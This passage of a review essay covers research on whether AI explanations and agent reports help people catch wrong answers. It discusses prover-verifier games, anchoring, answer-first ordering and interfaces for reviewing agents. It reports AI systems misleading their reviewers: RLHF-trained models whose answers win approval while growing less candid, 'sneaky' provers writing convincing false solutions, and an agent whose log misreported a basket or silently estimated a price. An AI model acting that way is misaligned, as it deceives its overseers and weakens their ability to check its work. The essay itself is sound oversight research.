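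The human judgements are still informative, because people did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. The study therefore shows what can happen when the reward comes from a judge who cannot check the answers. It is weak evidence that a well-built training process would have the same effect. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers separate evidence that a model's answers can win approval while becoming less candid. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's responses received the top rating for satisfaction, but its language became more misleading. On questions testing political neutrality, for instance, weasel words increased by about 9.8 per cent and empty rhetoric by about 6.1 per cent.

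### Rewarding checkable answers or approved ones

Kirchner's helpful prover also received more reward for convincing answers, but only when they were correct. Convincing wrong answers lowered its reward, and the verifier later trained on the wrong answers that earlier verifiers had mistaken for correct ones. The model in Wen's question task had neither safeguard. It received as much reward for a convincing wrong answer as for a right one, and its reward model was never retrained on its errors.

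Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version of their game closer to training on approval, in which they dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover for the verifier's score alone. In each round they trained the prover until fewer than a fifth of its answers were correct, though its score had gone up. The verifier generally became harder to fool from round to round, because it still trained on solutions labelled right or wrong. People's accuracy in judging the solutions didn't change significantly in the same flawed pilot that produced the results for sneaky solutions. Readable text is therefore most likely to help a reviewer if the training penalizes answers that are readable but false.

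*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes prover-verifier games as optimizing for legible reasoning rather than true conclusions. This understates the role of correctness in training, because the helpful prover loses reward for convincing wrong answers. But the description is still a fair warning about the finished model, which gets about 40 per cent of problems wrong and writes its wrong answers in the same clear style as its right ones.

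Developers can penalize false answers only if they know which ones are false. The game relied on maths problems with known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues expect it to be less useful where correct answers are too hard or expensive to collect. A computer can check whether some of an agent's claims are true, but on tasks without clear criteria for success, developers are likely to rely on human approval instead.

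### Weak models as stand-ins for human readers

The prover-verifier game avoids the expense of human readers during training by using a small model in their place. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions that were easier for the small model to check were also easier for people. The result depended on the verifier's size. Training behaved similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and one solution to the problem about Shawna's father ended with a sum of money as the answer. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, perhaps because such a prover can predict the verifier's mistakes and exploit them. The researchers couldn't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both cases.

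In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied how well weak models can use the reasoning traces of stronger ones. They cut each trace off at various points, gave the beginning to a weak model and recorded whether it could reach the right answer from there. A trace scores well if it helps the weak model throughout, and badly if it skips steps that only a strong model could fill in. They compared 12 open models on about 84,000 traces from competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles.

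More accurate models tended to write less helpful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, answered 81 per cent of the problems correctly but ranked eleventh of the 12 for helpfulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking, among the three most accurate, ranked first, so a capable model can write traces that weaker ones can use. Ordinary training does little to encourage this, since the reward models that Roytburg and colleagues tested gave almost no extra reward for helpful traces.

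They also asked weak models to judge whether whole traces were correct. In maths, when a weak model flagged a trace as wrong, the flag was correct much more often if the trace came from a model whose traces had scored well. In science, this relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. They think this is because a weak model can follow the steps of a calculation but can't confirm a fact about chemistry that it never learned. Human readers who are new to the field might also lack that knowledge, though experts would have it.

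In these tests, models read other models' traces, and Roytburg and colleagues note that legibility for people could differ. Length is one likely reason, because the most helpful traces tended to be long. Those from three of the five best-scoring models averaged between about 3,800 and 4,800 tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 11 to 14 minutes to read one, while a small model would need far less. The engineer with ten minutes before a meeting might do better with a shorter, less complete account.

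People's ratings give more reason for caution. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared kinds of reasoning traces as training data and asked people to rate them. Traces from DeepSeek's R1 model improved the trained models most, but people rated them the least predictable and comprehensible and the most frustrating to read. Correct traces generated by an algorithm were easiest for people and helped the models least. This doesn't contradict Kirchner's result, because learning from a text is a different task from checking it. But it does show that text useful to a model can be nearly useless to a person, as the commenter on the LessWrong post feared.

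People can still make mistakes when checking a text that suits human readers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person may get even a prescribed check wrong, whereas the theory behind these games assumes a reliable verifier. Developers could measure how often this happens with a modest amount of human judging, since Kirchner's main study took at most 300 hours (75 people for up to four hours each).

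## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch wrong answers

Training changes a model's answers as well as its writing, so the prover-verifier and RLHF experiments can't isolate the effect of the writing. Other researchers fix the answers in advance. They show people right and wrong answers with different explanations, or with none, and count how many of each people accept. In these studies, an explanation is anything an AI offers to support its answer, such as highlighted words, a worked solution or a paragraph of reasons.

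### Better discrimination and greater acceptance

Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. An explanation can improve it, or can merely persuade people to accept more answers, both right and wrong.

Average accuracy can hide the difference. In the invented example below, a reviewer judges 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong.

| Explanation | Right answers accepted, out of 90 | Wrong answers accepted, out of 10 | Correct judgements, out of 100 | False acceptance rate |
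|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 4 | 78 | 40% |
| Persuasive | 81 | 8 | 83 | 80% |
| Easy to check | 81 | 1 | 90 | 10% |

The persuasive explanation raises the reviewer's accuracy from 78 to 83 per cent, but it also doubles the false acceptance rate. Overall accuracy improves because right answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Justified or Just Convincing?* that someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90 per cent of the time will be 90 per cent accurate without reading anything. The reviewer in the bottom row, who catches nine errors in ten, has the same accuracy. A fairer score averages the reviewer's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones. That score is 70 per cent with no explanation, 55 per cent with the persuasive one, 90 per cent with the checkable one and 50 per cent for accepting everything.

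Overreliance figures are hard to compare between experiments that offer different numbers of answer options. Someone who ignores the AI and guesses at random will agree with a wrong answer half the time if there are two options, and a quarter of the time if there are four.

### Explanations that raise acceptance of both

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people online and had about 100 in each condition after screening. Some decided whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative. Others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the LSAT questions, about as accurate as people working alone. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text in the reviews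 and a short written argument for the LSAT.

Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy. On beer reviews, people were right 89 per cent of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. But on beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong about book reviews, however, accuracy was about 5 per cent higher with explanations than without. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants may have learned to rely on the AI less.

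When a researcher chose the highlights in the beer reviews, 53 per cent of participants found the explanations useful, compared with 38 per cent when the AI chose them, but accuracy did not improve significantly. The researchers also tried showing arguments for the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then followed the AI less often, but they still had to work out the right answer themselves, and overall accuracy stayed about the same.

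Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI's answers. In written comments, about 17 per cent of users on the review tasks described doing so, compared with only 2 per cent on the LSAT. Bansal and colleagues think the LSAT figure may be lower because an LSAT argument takes more effort to verify.

### Making checks cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, directly tested how the effort of checking an AI's answers affects overreliance on them. They argue that people weigh the work of checking against what they stand to gain, so they often accept an answer unchecked if checking is nearly as hard as doing the task. In five studies with 731 people, participants had to find the true exit of a maze from four options. In most of the studies, a simulated AI suggested the right exit 80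 per cent of the time. Some people saw only its suggestion, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced overreliance and raised overall accuracy. Most of the AI's suggestions were right, so people probably didn't achieve this by rejecting more suggestions indiscriminately.

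Other participants received the path in words ("left, left, up, right") and had to trace it on the maze themselves. They overrelied more than people who saw the path highlighted, and about as much as people who saw no path. When the highlighted path turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

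The written and highlighted paths contained the same information, so the result is good evidence that presentation alone can help people catch errors. But the researchers made the explanations ideal for checking, since every wrong answer came with a visible fault.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Fok and Weld examined 29 results from earlier studies to see when a person and an AI together did better than either alone. This happened in all five cases where the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened without the explanation. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, which weakens this evidence.

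Highlighting the text that supports an answer can let a reader verify the answer in some tasks but not in others. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source, a reader can confirm the answer quickly. If it labels a film review positive and highlights the opening praise for the special effects, a reader may agree without reaching the end, where the reviewer says the film was terrible.

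An accurate explanation can also leave out what the reader needs to check the answer. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits and ask which has the shortest route. Highlighting the path to one exit shows that a route exists, but the reader needs to see the paths to all three to confirm that it is the shortest. Similarly, an agent that reports choosing the fastest of three designs would have to give all three timings.

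They also warn against treating every accepted error as bad judgement. If an AI is right 99.999 per cent of the time and a person 60 per cent, the person is sensible to accept the AI's answer even when it turns out to be wrong. The error still goes uncaught, but telling the person to be more sceptical would do more harm than good.

### Length, tone, sources and contradictions

Several experiments have isolated the features that make language models' explanations convincing. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) varied length and tone. In one experiment, 179 people each estimated how likely a model's answers to 40 exam or trivia questions were to be right. Some explanations were long, some were short, and some gave only the answer and how sure the model was. The tone ranged from "I am not sure" to "I am sure".

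People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were right. The researchers measured how well people could tell by picking a right answer and a wrong one at random and calculating how often a person had rated the right one higher. Chance is 50 per cent. People scored 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with no reasons, a difference too small to be meaningful. The models' internal probabilities scored about 75 to 78 per cent on the same measure, so they contained useful information about errors that readers weren't getting.

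A confident tone also raised people's confidence, but tone can be informative if it matches the model's internal probability. When Steyvers and colleagues counted only the cases where tone and probability matched, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. Zhu and colleagues found much less benefit when they rewrote a model's least certain explanations to sound uncertain. Hedging every explanation worked about as well, because the models' certainty was often a poor guide to which answers were wrong. The results may differ partly because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions spread across the range of model confidence, so differences in tone carried more information.

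*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared reasons with sources. The researchers gave 308 people eight hard factual questions each, all with two possible answers. An assistant called Theta answered the questions, and half its answers were wrong. The researchers had prepared its text with ChatGPT and taken its links from Perplexity, an AI search engine. The table shows how often people's final answers agreed with Theta's.

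| What came with Theta's answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

As in the invented example, an explanation alone raised average accuracy, from 44.5 to 47.7 per cent, even though people accepted more wrong answers. With sources alone, people agreed more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, and average accuracy reached 52.6 per cent. The false acceptance rates are high partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones.

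Of the 308 participants, 189 didn't open any sources. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had sources but didn't open them. People chose whether to open the sources, so some of this gap may be because more careful people were more likely to click. The links were genuine and mostly accurate, but some participants said that just seeing links made an answer more credible, which suggests that bad links could increase overreliance.

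Visible contradictions also helped people catch wrong answers. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7 per cent of the contradictory responses and 83.3 per cent of the consistent ones, though the size of the effect is uncertain because only three questions had contradictory explanations. Deleting the two populations would make the Brazil explanation smoother but remove the best clue that it was wrong. RLHF removed the same kind of clue in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

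People are poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them understand. In Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. With the model's explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. In Si and colleagues' fact-checking study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people given AI explanations or retrieved passages had an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when their judgements were wrong.

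### Rewriting the same reasoning

Two recent studies varied clarity more directly and reached different results. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 people each check ten solutions to grade-school maths problems and identify the faulty step in any that were wrong. Everyone saw the same kind of reasoning in one of four formats. People detected 73.5 per cent of errors in ordinary text, 80.6 per cent when they could click through colour-coded steps, 82.5 per cent in a layout like computer code and 85.6 per cent in a diagram. They were also faster with the diagram, taking about 58 seconds per question instead of 65.

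The gain is substantial, and general suspicion alone wouldn't have produced it, because people had to locate each error. But 450 of the 500 solutions in the pool were wrong, so the study provides little evidence on whether the clearer formats also led people to reject correct ones. The new formats also changed more than the wording. They put a summary of the problem beside the solution and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared, which made it easier to trace a number back to the question.

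Zhu and colleagues took answers from three small models and had another model rewrite the reasoning as numbered steps, in a more professional style, or in simpler language, without changing the answer. Three other models then judged whether each answer was right. The researchers scored the judges separately on right and wrong answers, and on cases that were easy or hard to judge without the reasoning, then averaged the four results. An average of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

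None of the styles helped consistently. On grade-school maths, all three lowered the score for every model, and simplification lowered it the most, by up to 0.08. On harder maths and factual questions, the changes were small and mixed. Adding information worked better. For maths, the researchers compared each solution with other attempts at the same problem and wrote any disagreements into the text, which raised scores by 0.024 to 0.083. For factual questions, they had a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful ones, which raised scores by 0.026 to 0.086.

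The difference in who did the checking may partly explain why the two studies' results differ. Zhu and colleagues' judges were models, which don't get tired or lose their place in a dense paragraph, so they had little to gain from a layout that saves effort. Their result is therefore weak evidence that clearer layout fails to help people. The fall in scores on easy maths is harder to dismiss. One possible cause is that simplifying a solution removes details that would have exposed the mistake.

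A test with 19 students examined only whether seeing the reasoning helped at all. The students judged 83.6 per cent of answers correctly without it and 80.9 per cent with it, a difference of about four judgements out of 152. That difference is too small to show that the reasoning did harm, and there was no sign that it helped.

A study by Zhu and colleagues gives more reason to worry that polished reasoning hides mistakes. They looked at wrong maths answers from one small model that judges would have accepted if they had seen only the answer. When the judges also saw the model's reasoning, they caught 71.7 per cent of these answers before the model was trained on preferences and 60.2 per cent afterwards. The researchers suggest that more fluent reasoning removed cues that something was wrong.

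### Which features of a report should help

A report is most likely to help a reviewer if it makes the work easier to check or leaves visible evidence of an error. In the engineer's case, it would help to write "three tests fail, all in the date code" and then give the command that reruns them. A link to the test log would also help, as would a count of passed and failed tests, which would reveal an error if it didn't add up to 400. Plain wording also helps if the reader's main difficulty is understanding the report.

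Extra length and a confident tone make people trust answers more without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, unless the length adds something checkable or the tone reflects how likely the answer is to be wrong. Polish probably has the same effect, but the evidence is indirect because none of these experiments compared people's judgments of the same wrong answer in rough and polished prose.

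### From single questions to hours of work

Participants spent about 17 seconds on each beer review and a minute on each LSAT question, and nearly everything they needed was on the screen. An engineer reviewing an AI model's overnight work has dozens of claims to consider, and most of the evidence is in files and logs. Other studies cover that kind of review and the interfaces built for it.

The finding about easy checks may matter even more for agents. In the maze studies, the highlighted path helped most when the task was hardest to do alone, and redoing nine hours of programming is far harder than solving a large maze. The engineer also has more at stake than the study participants, who had 50 cents at stake. But the AI in these experiments was wrong often enough to keep people alert, and someone who has received 50 good reports in a row may stop opening the links.

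We also learn little about omissions from these experiments, because the researchers usually put the wrong answer in plain view. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, studied something closer to delegating a job. They gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing a flat or planning a trip, each with three firm requirements. An assistant then made recommendations, and two of the three that each person received broke one requirement. Half the participants first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences.

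Those who answered the questions felt better understood and more satisfied, but they spent less time reviewing the responses and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept faults in parts of the task that the questions had covered. The responses followed the preferences they had just stated, which may have made those parts seem settled.

Participants could find the fault just by comparing the response with the original request. Six of the 21 people in a pilot noticed that the response broke a requirement. Of the 180 people in the main study, 143 said they always or often compared options and checked details themselves when using AI.

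## Experiments on giving the answer first

A reader may judge an agent's work differently if the same sentences come in a different order. A model is also more likely to be wrong if it states an answer before working it out.

### The case for answer-first reports

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers, recommends telling the model to "lead with the outcome". When the model finishes a task, its first sentence should say what happened or what it found, followed by the details and reasons. The suggested prompt also includes the point that after a long unwatched session, the final message is the user's first look at any of the work.

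If the engineer has ten such messages to read before a meeting, they can see from the opening sentences which jobs failed and start with those. Knowing the conclusion also makes the evidence easier to judge, because a paragraph about time zones means little until the reader learns that it explains three failed tests.

People were putting the main point first long before AI. News reporters open with the main event, military writers put the "bottom line up front", and scientists summarize their findings in an abstract. These customs suit readers who may stop early. Their long use is good evidence that busy people like them, but not that they help readers find more errors, since a hurried reader sees a false headline as quickly as a true one.

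### Anchoring on the AI's answer

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first answer one sees. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested for it with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers alongside the X-rays. The other eight recorded a provisional judgement first, then saw the AI's answers and could change their own.

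| | AI's answers shown from the start | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clearer findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clearer findings) | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The "clearer findings" are those on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least. Accuracy over all findings was about the same in both groups (91 and 90 per cent), but it is a poor measure because only 7 per cent of the findings were present. Someone who marked every finding absent would have scored 93 per cent.

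The best evidence of anchoring comes from borderline cases. The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60 per cent, so findings just above and just below that line were nearly alike except for the flag. Radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start reported 20 per cent of the findings just below the line and 48 per cent of those just above it. Those who judged first reported 25 and 40 per cent. The flag influenced both groups, but had more influence on those who saw it from the start.

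It is less certain that anchoring caused mistakes. In a study this small, the four-point difference in accuracy when the AI was wrong could easily be chance. The AI's influence also varied by type of finding. Radiologists who saw its answers from the start reported 73 per cent of the flagged findings that radiologists often dispute, compared with 64 per cent for those who judged first. There was almost no gap for the remaining findings, and a gap of only two points for life-threatening ones. These comparisons are only suggestive, because Fogliato and colleagues made them after seeing the main results. Earlier experiments with lay participants also had mixed results. Green and Chen found a marginal gain from deciding first, while a study that Fogliato worked on detected no anchoring.

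Judging first took no extra time, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but it had drawbacks. The radiologists who judged first rated the AI's help with speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group. They also hardly used its advice, changing 70 of 10,560 judgements, equal to about 5 per cent of the number on which they had first disagreed with the AI. When they reported a finding that the AI hadn't flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent in the other group. People may anchor on their own first answer as well as on the AI's.

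### Making people think before they see the answer

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared several ways of slowing people down. They asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once, and some of them also saw a note when the AI was unsure. Others had to make a choice they could later revise, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

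The researchers grouped the three slower designs together. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient to remove, and how often they followed the AI's wrong suggestion.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Slower designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

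When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately did slightly worse than random guessing, which would have been right about 10 per cent of the time. On those questions, the slower designs recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost by having the AI's help. Overall accuracy barely changed, so people in the slower designs probably also relied less on the AI's correct suggestions.

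People found the slower designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. Across all designs, people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose a review tool by user satisfaction might pick one that lets more errors through. The three slower designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

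Two newer studies also suggest that people find it hard to set aside an answer they have seen. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) covers 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. In that study, people who saw the AI's answers adopted wrong ones more often than not. The same pattern didn't appear when people worked on parts of a question without seeing the AI's answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people saw an AI's prediction and then its explanation. When the prediction was wrong, they were right about 34 per cent of the time both before and after reading the explanation, although the sample was small.

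These four experiments are only indirect evidence about the order of a report, because none of them changed that order. A radiologist who makes a judgment before seeing the answer looks at the X-ray itself, whereas someone reading an answer-last report sees only the evidence that the agent selected. That evidence can lead the reader towards the agent's conclusion before the agent states it. A direct test would give reviewers the same reports in both orders, include some faulty work, and compare how often they accepted the faulty work in each order.

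### Answer order and the model's accuracy

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on the text before it, so reasoning written after an answer cannot change that answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed that this mattered for the models of the time. They gave Google's LaMDA model a few solved maths problems to imitate, then tested it on new ones. When the examples contained only answers, LaMDA solved 6.5 per cent of the new problems. It solved 14.3 per cent when the examples gave the reasoning before the answer, and 6.1 per cent when they gave it after.

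On that evidence, a rule to answer first would have made models less accurate. Many current models avoid the problem by thinking before they reply, so the first line the user reads may follow thousands of words of reasoning. *Post-Reasoning* (Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2026) tested answer-first replies with thinking off and on. The table shows the share of problems solved by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on the AMC 10, an American school maths competition.

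| Prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on, at a low level |
|---|---|---|
| State the answer immediately | 27.2% | 72.4% |
| State the answer immediately, then justify it | 29.0% | 79.3% |

Even a low level of thinking raised the accuracy of answer-first replies by about 50 percentage points. The researchers didn't test replies that gave the visible reasoning first, so answering first could still lower accuracy slightly.

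Sin and colleagues also found a small benefit that Wei and colleagues had not. With thinking off, asking models to justify their answers afterwards improved accuracy in about 85 per cent of 117 combinations of model and test. They suggest that a model prepares for later text while it writes the answer, so asking for a justification can improve the answer itself.

But an instruction to answer at once can make some models skip their thinking. Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, did no thinking on 78 per cent of the problems from an easier competition and solved only 23.5 per cent of them. When the prompt also asked for a justification, the model solved 91.8 per cent. Developers who want answer-first reports should make clear that the instruction applies to the report, not to the work behind it.

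Anthropic's largest current models seem less prone to this failure. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, the thinking comes before the reply, and developers cannot turn it off on Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* adds that telling the model to answer directly didn't stop it from thinking at medium effort or above, where effort is a setting that controls how much work the model puts into a response. However, Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* notes that Claude may skip thinking on simple requests at low and medium effort, and developers can still turn thinking off on the smaller Haiku 5.5.

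The risk is smaller still for an agent's final report, because the agent usually writes it after doing the work. If the tests have already run, the agent can copy "397 of 400 pass" from the results. But a judgement it forms only while writing, such as whether the three failures matter, could still be less accurate if the agent states it before thinking it through.

Even when a model thinks before answering, its report still has to explain how the reader can check the answer, because Anthropic shows users at most a summary of the thinking. Putting the reasons before the answer also wouldn't guarantee that they produced it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that models often settle on an answer before writing their reasoning.

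### One finding in two orders

Suppose the agent that translated the engineer's program finds that the old and new versions handle time zones differently. (UTC is the standard time from which time zones count.) An answer-first report might read:

> The translation is not ready to release. In the company's time zone, 3 of the 400 tests fail, all in the date code, and `cargo test dates` reruns them. The C program reads times as local time, but the Rust program reads them as UTC. With the computer set to UTC, all 400 tests pass.

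An answer-last report can use exactly the same sentences:

> The C program reads times as local time, but the Rust program reads them as UTC. With the computer set to UTC, all 400 tests pass. In the company's own time zone, 3 of the 400 tests fail, all in the date code. `cargo test dates` reruns them. The translation is not ready to release.

After reading two sentences of the answer-first report, the engineer knows the verdict and can confirm the failures with one command. The first two sentences of the answer-last report can also be checked, by setting the computer to UTC and running the 400 tests. All of them will pass, and an engineer who stops there may conclude that the translation works. Every sentence in the report is true and easy to check, but this engineer misses the problem because it comes later in the report.

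If the agent instead wrongly writes "The translation is ready to release" and the other three sentences stay the same, an engineer who reads that verdict first may dismiss the failures as a quirk of the computer's settings. If the verdict comes last, the engineer reads about the failures first and may realize that customers would see the wrong times. Answer-first order is therefore most helpful when the agent's conclusion is right, but the reader doesn't yet know whether it is.

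The agent could reduce this risk by opening with "3 of the 400 tests fail" and giving its view on the release only after the evidence. The report would still be answer-first, but a reader could confirm its opening by running one command. This fits the findings on the radiologists, who relied on the AI's early answers mainly where the evidence was open to dispute.

### Writing down an expected result first

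Before opening the report, reviewers could also write down what they expect, to protect themselves from anchoring. The engineer might write that all 400 tests should pass, that the agent should not have edited any of them, and that both programs should produce the same invoices for last month. This takes a minute or two, and the report can still open with the outcome.

The list would also help engineers catch omissions. If the report never mentions the invoices, an engineer who has just written them down will probably notice, but one who starts with "the translation works" may not think of them.

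The experiments support this idea only in part, because the radiologists and the people choosing ingredients could study the problem and reach their own answer. The engineer hasn't read the new code and can only write down what success would look like. That may be an advantage, since people are probably less attached to a list of requirements than to a diagnosis they have made. But such a list works best for jobs with a definite result. Someone who asks an agent why sales fell in March may have no useful expectation, or may have a wrong one and reject a correct but surprising answer.

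Reviewers would also have to keep writing the list. In both main experiments, the software controlled when people saw the AI's answer, and the radiologists who had to judge first found the AI less useful. An engineer with ten minutes and a finished report on the screen will be tempted to skip the list. Osmani's advice to say at the start what would count as finished would avoid this. A company could collect the list when the engineer assigns the job and display it beside the report.

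## Studies of people reviewing agents' reports

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work, with twelve people in each. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, tested something close to a list of requirements displayed beside the agent's answer. Their final design helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but people accepted just as many wrong answers. These studies and related ones from 2025 and 2026 changed layouts, links and summaries, or counted the errors people missed in agents' unmodified work, so none of them isolated the effect of clear prose.

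### What people missed in a step-by-step record

All three studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, runs code and saves files. It shows a plan that the user can edit, describes each action as it works, summarizes each group of actions and ends with a final answer. Screenshots appear next to the text.

In the first study, twelve employees of a large technology company each gave the agent three tasks at once: add a Hawaiian pizza to an online basket, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The researchers chose tasks on which the agent sometimes failed, and planted no errors themselves. In the completed attempts, the person and the agent together produced wrong results for 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations.

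The errors were small, but they changed the result. In six participants' aquarium calculations, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Only three of the six noticed, and none of those three arrived at the right total. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log recorded three items in the basket. The participant read this and believed it, although the browser showed only two. The log entry was easy to understand, so plainer wording would not have helped.

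Participants found the record long and repetitive. Many focused on the final answer and looked further only if something in it seemed wrong. But a total in dollars looks the same whether the agent read all the prices or guessed one of them. A final answer that opened with "I estimated the youth price" might have caught more people's attention, though the researchers didn't test this.

Some participants noticed a fault and accepted the work anyway. One received five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was "probably good enough". Five recipes probably are enough for a family choosing dinner, so counting accepted errors can make people seem worse at reviewing than they are.

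### A reasonable process with a wrong result

The researchers next mocked up three shorter summaries of the agent's work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A "citation" summary briefly explained the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for a correct answer, with ticks beside those the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions. The full record remained available with all three.

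Twelve people, eight of them from the opening study, judged nine finished tasks. Each design came with two wrong answers and one right one.

| Summary | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The ranking is only suggestive, because people used each design on different tasks, and the tasks for the specification may have been easier. People also spent about a third longer with the specification and consulted the full record more often, so the extra checking may explain its better score.

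Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and one thought that they might have followed similar steps themselves. But an agent can visit the right website, apply the right filter and then misread a price, and a flowchart of its plan doesn't show that mistake.

A well-written final report could mislead in the same way. "I translated the date code, ran the tests and fixed the failures" describes what a good engineer would do, whether or not the fixes worked. Other participants trusted wrong answers because evidence was attached, even though some had not looked through all of it.

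Participants particularly liked the list of assumptions because it revealed choices the agent could have made differently. One preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had failed to find. Tastes varied widely. On average, participants ranked the full record last for overall preference, but the eight people asked which display best supported checking ranked it first.

### A checklist linked to the evidence

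For the controlled study, the researchers kept the full record and added a checklist. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted this. A separate list showed the agent's assumptions. Clicking an item took the reader to the matching text or screenshot, with the important part highlighted.

The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but based it on the agent's own account. If the agent had wrongly recorded that a requirement was met, the reader saw a green tick next to it.

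Twelve new participants each judged eight answers to web research questions, four with the ordinary record and four with the checklist. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web. The counts in the table were calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| | Ordinary record | With checklist |
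|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 24 | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 24 | 11 | 11 |
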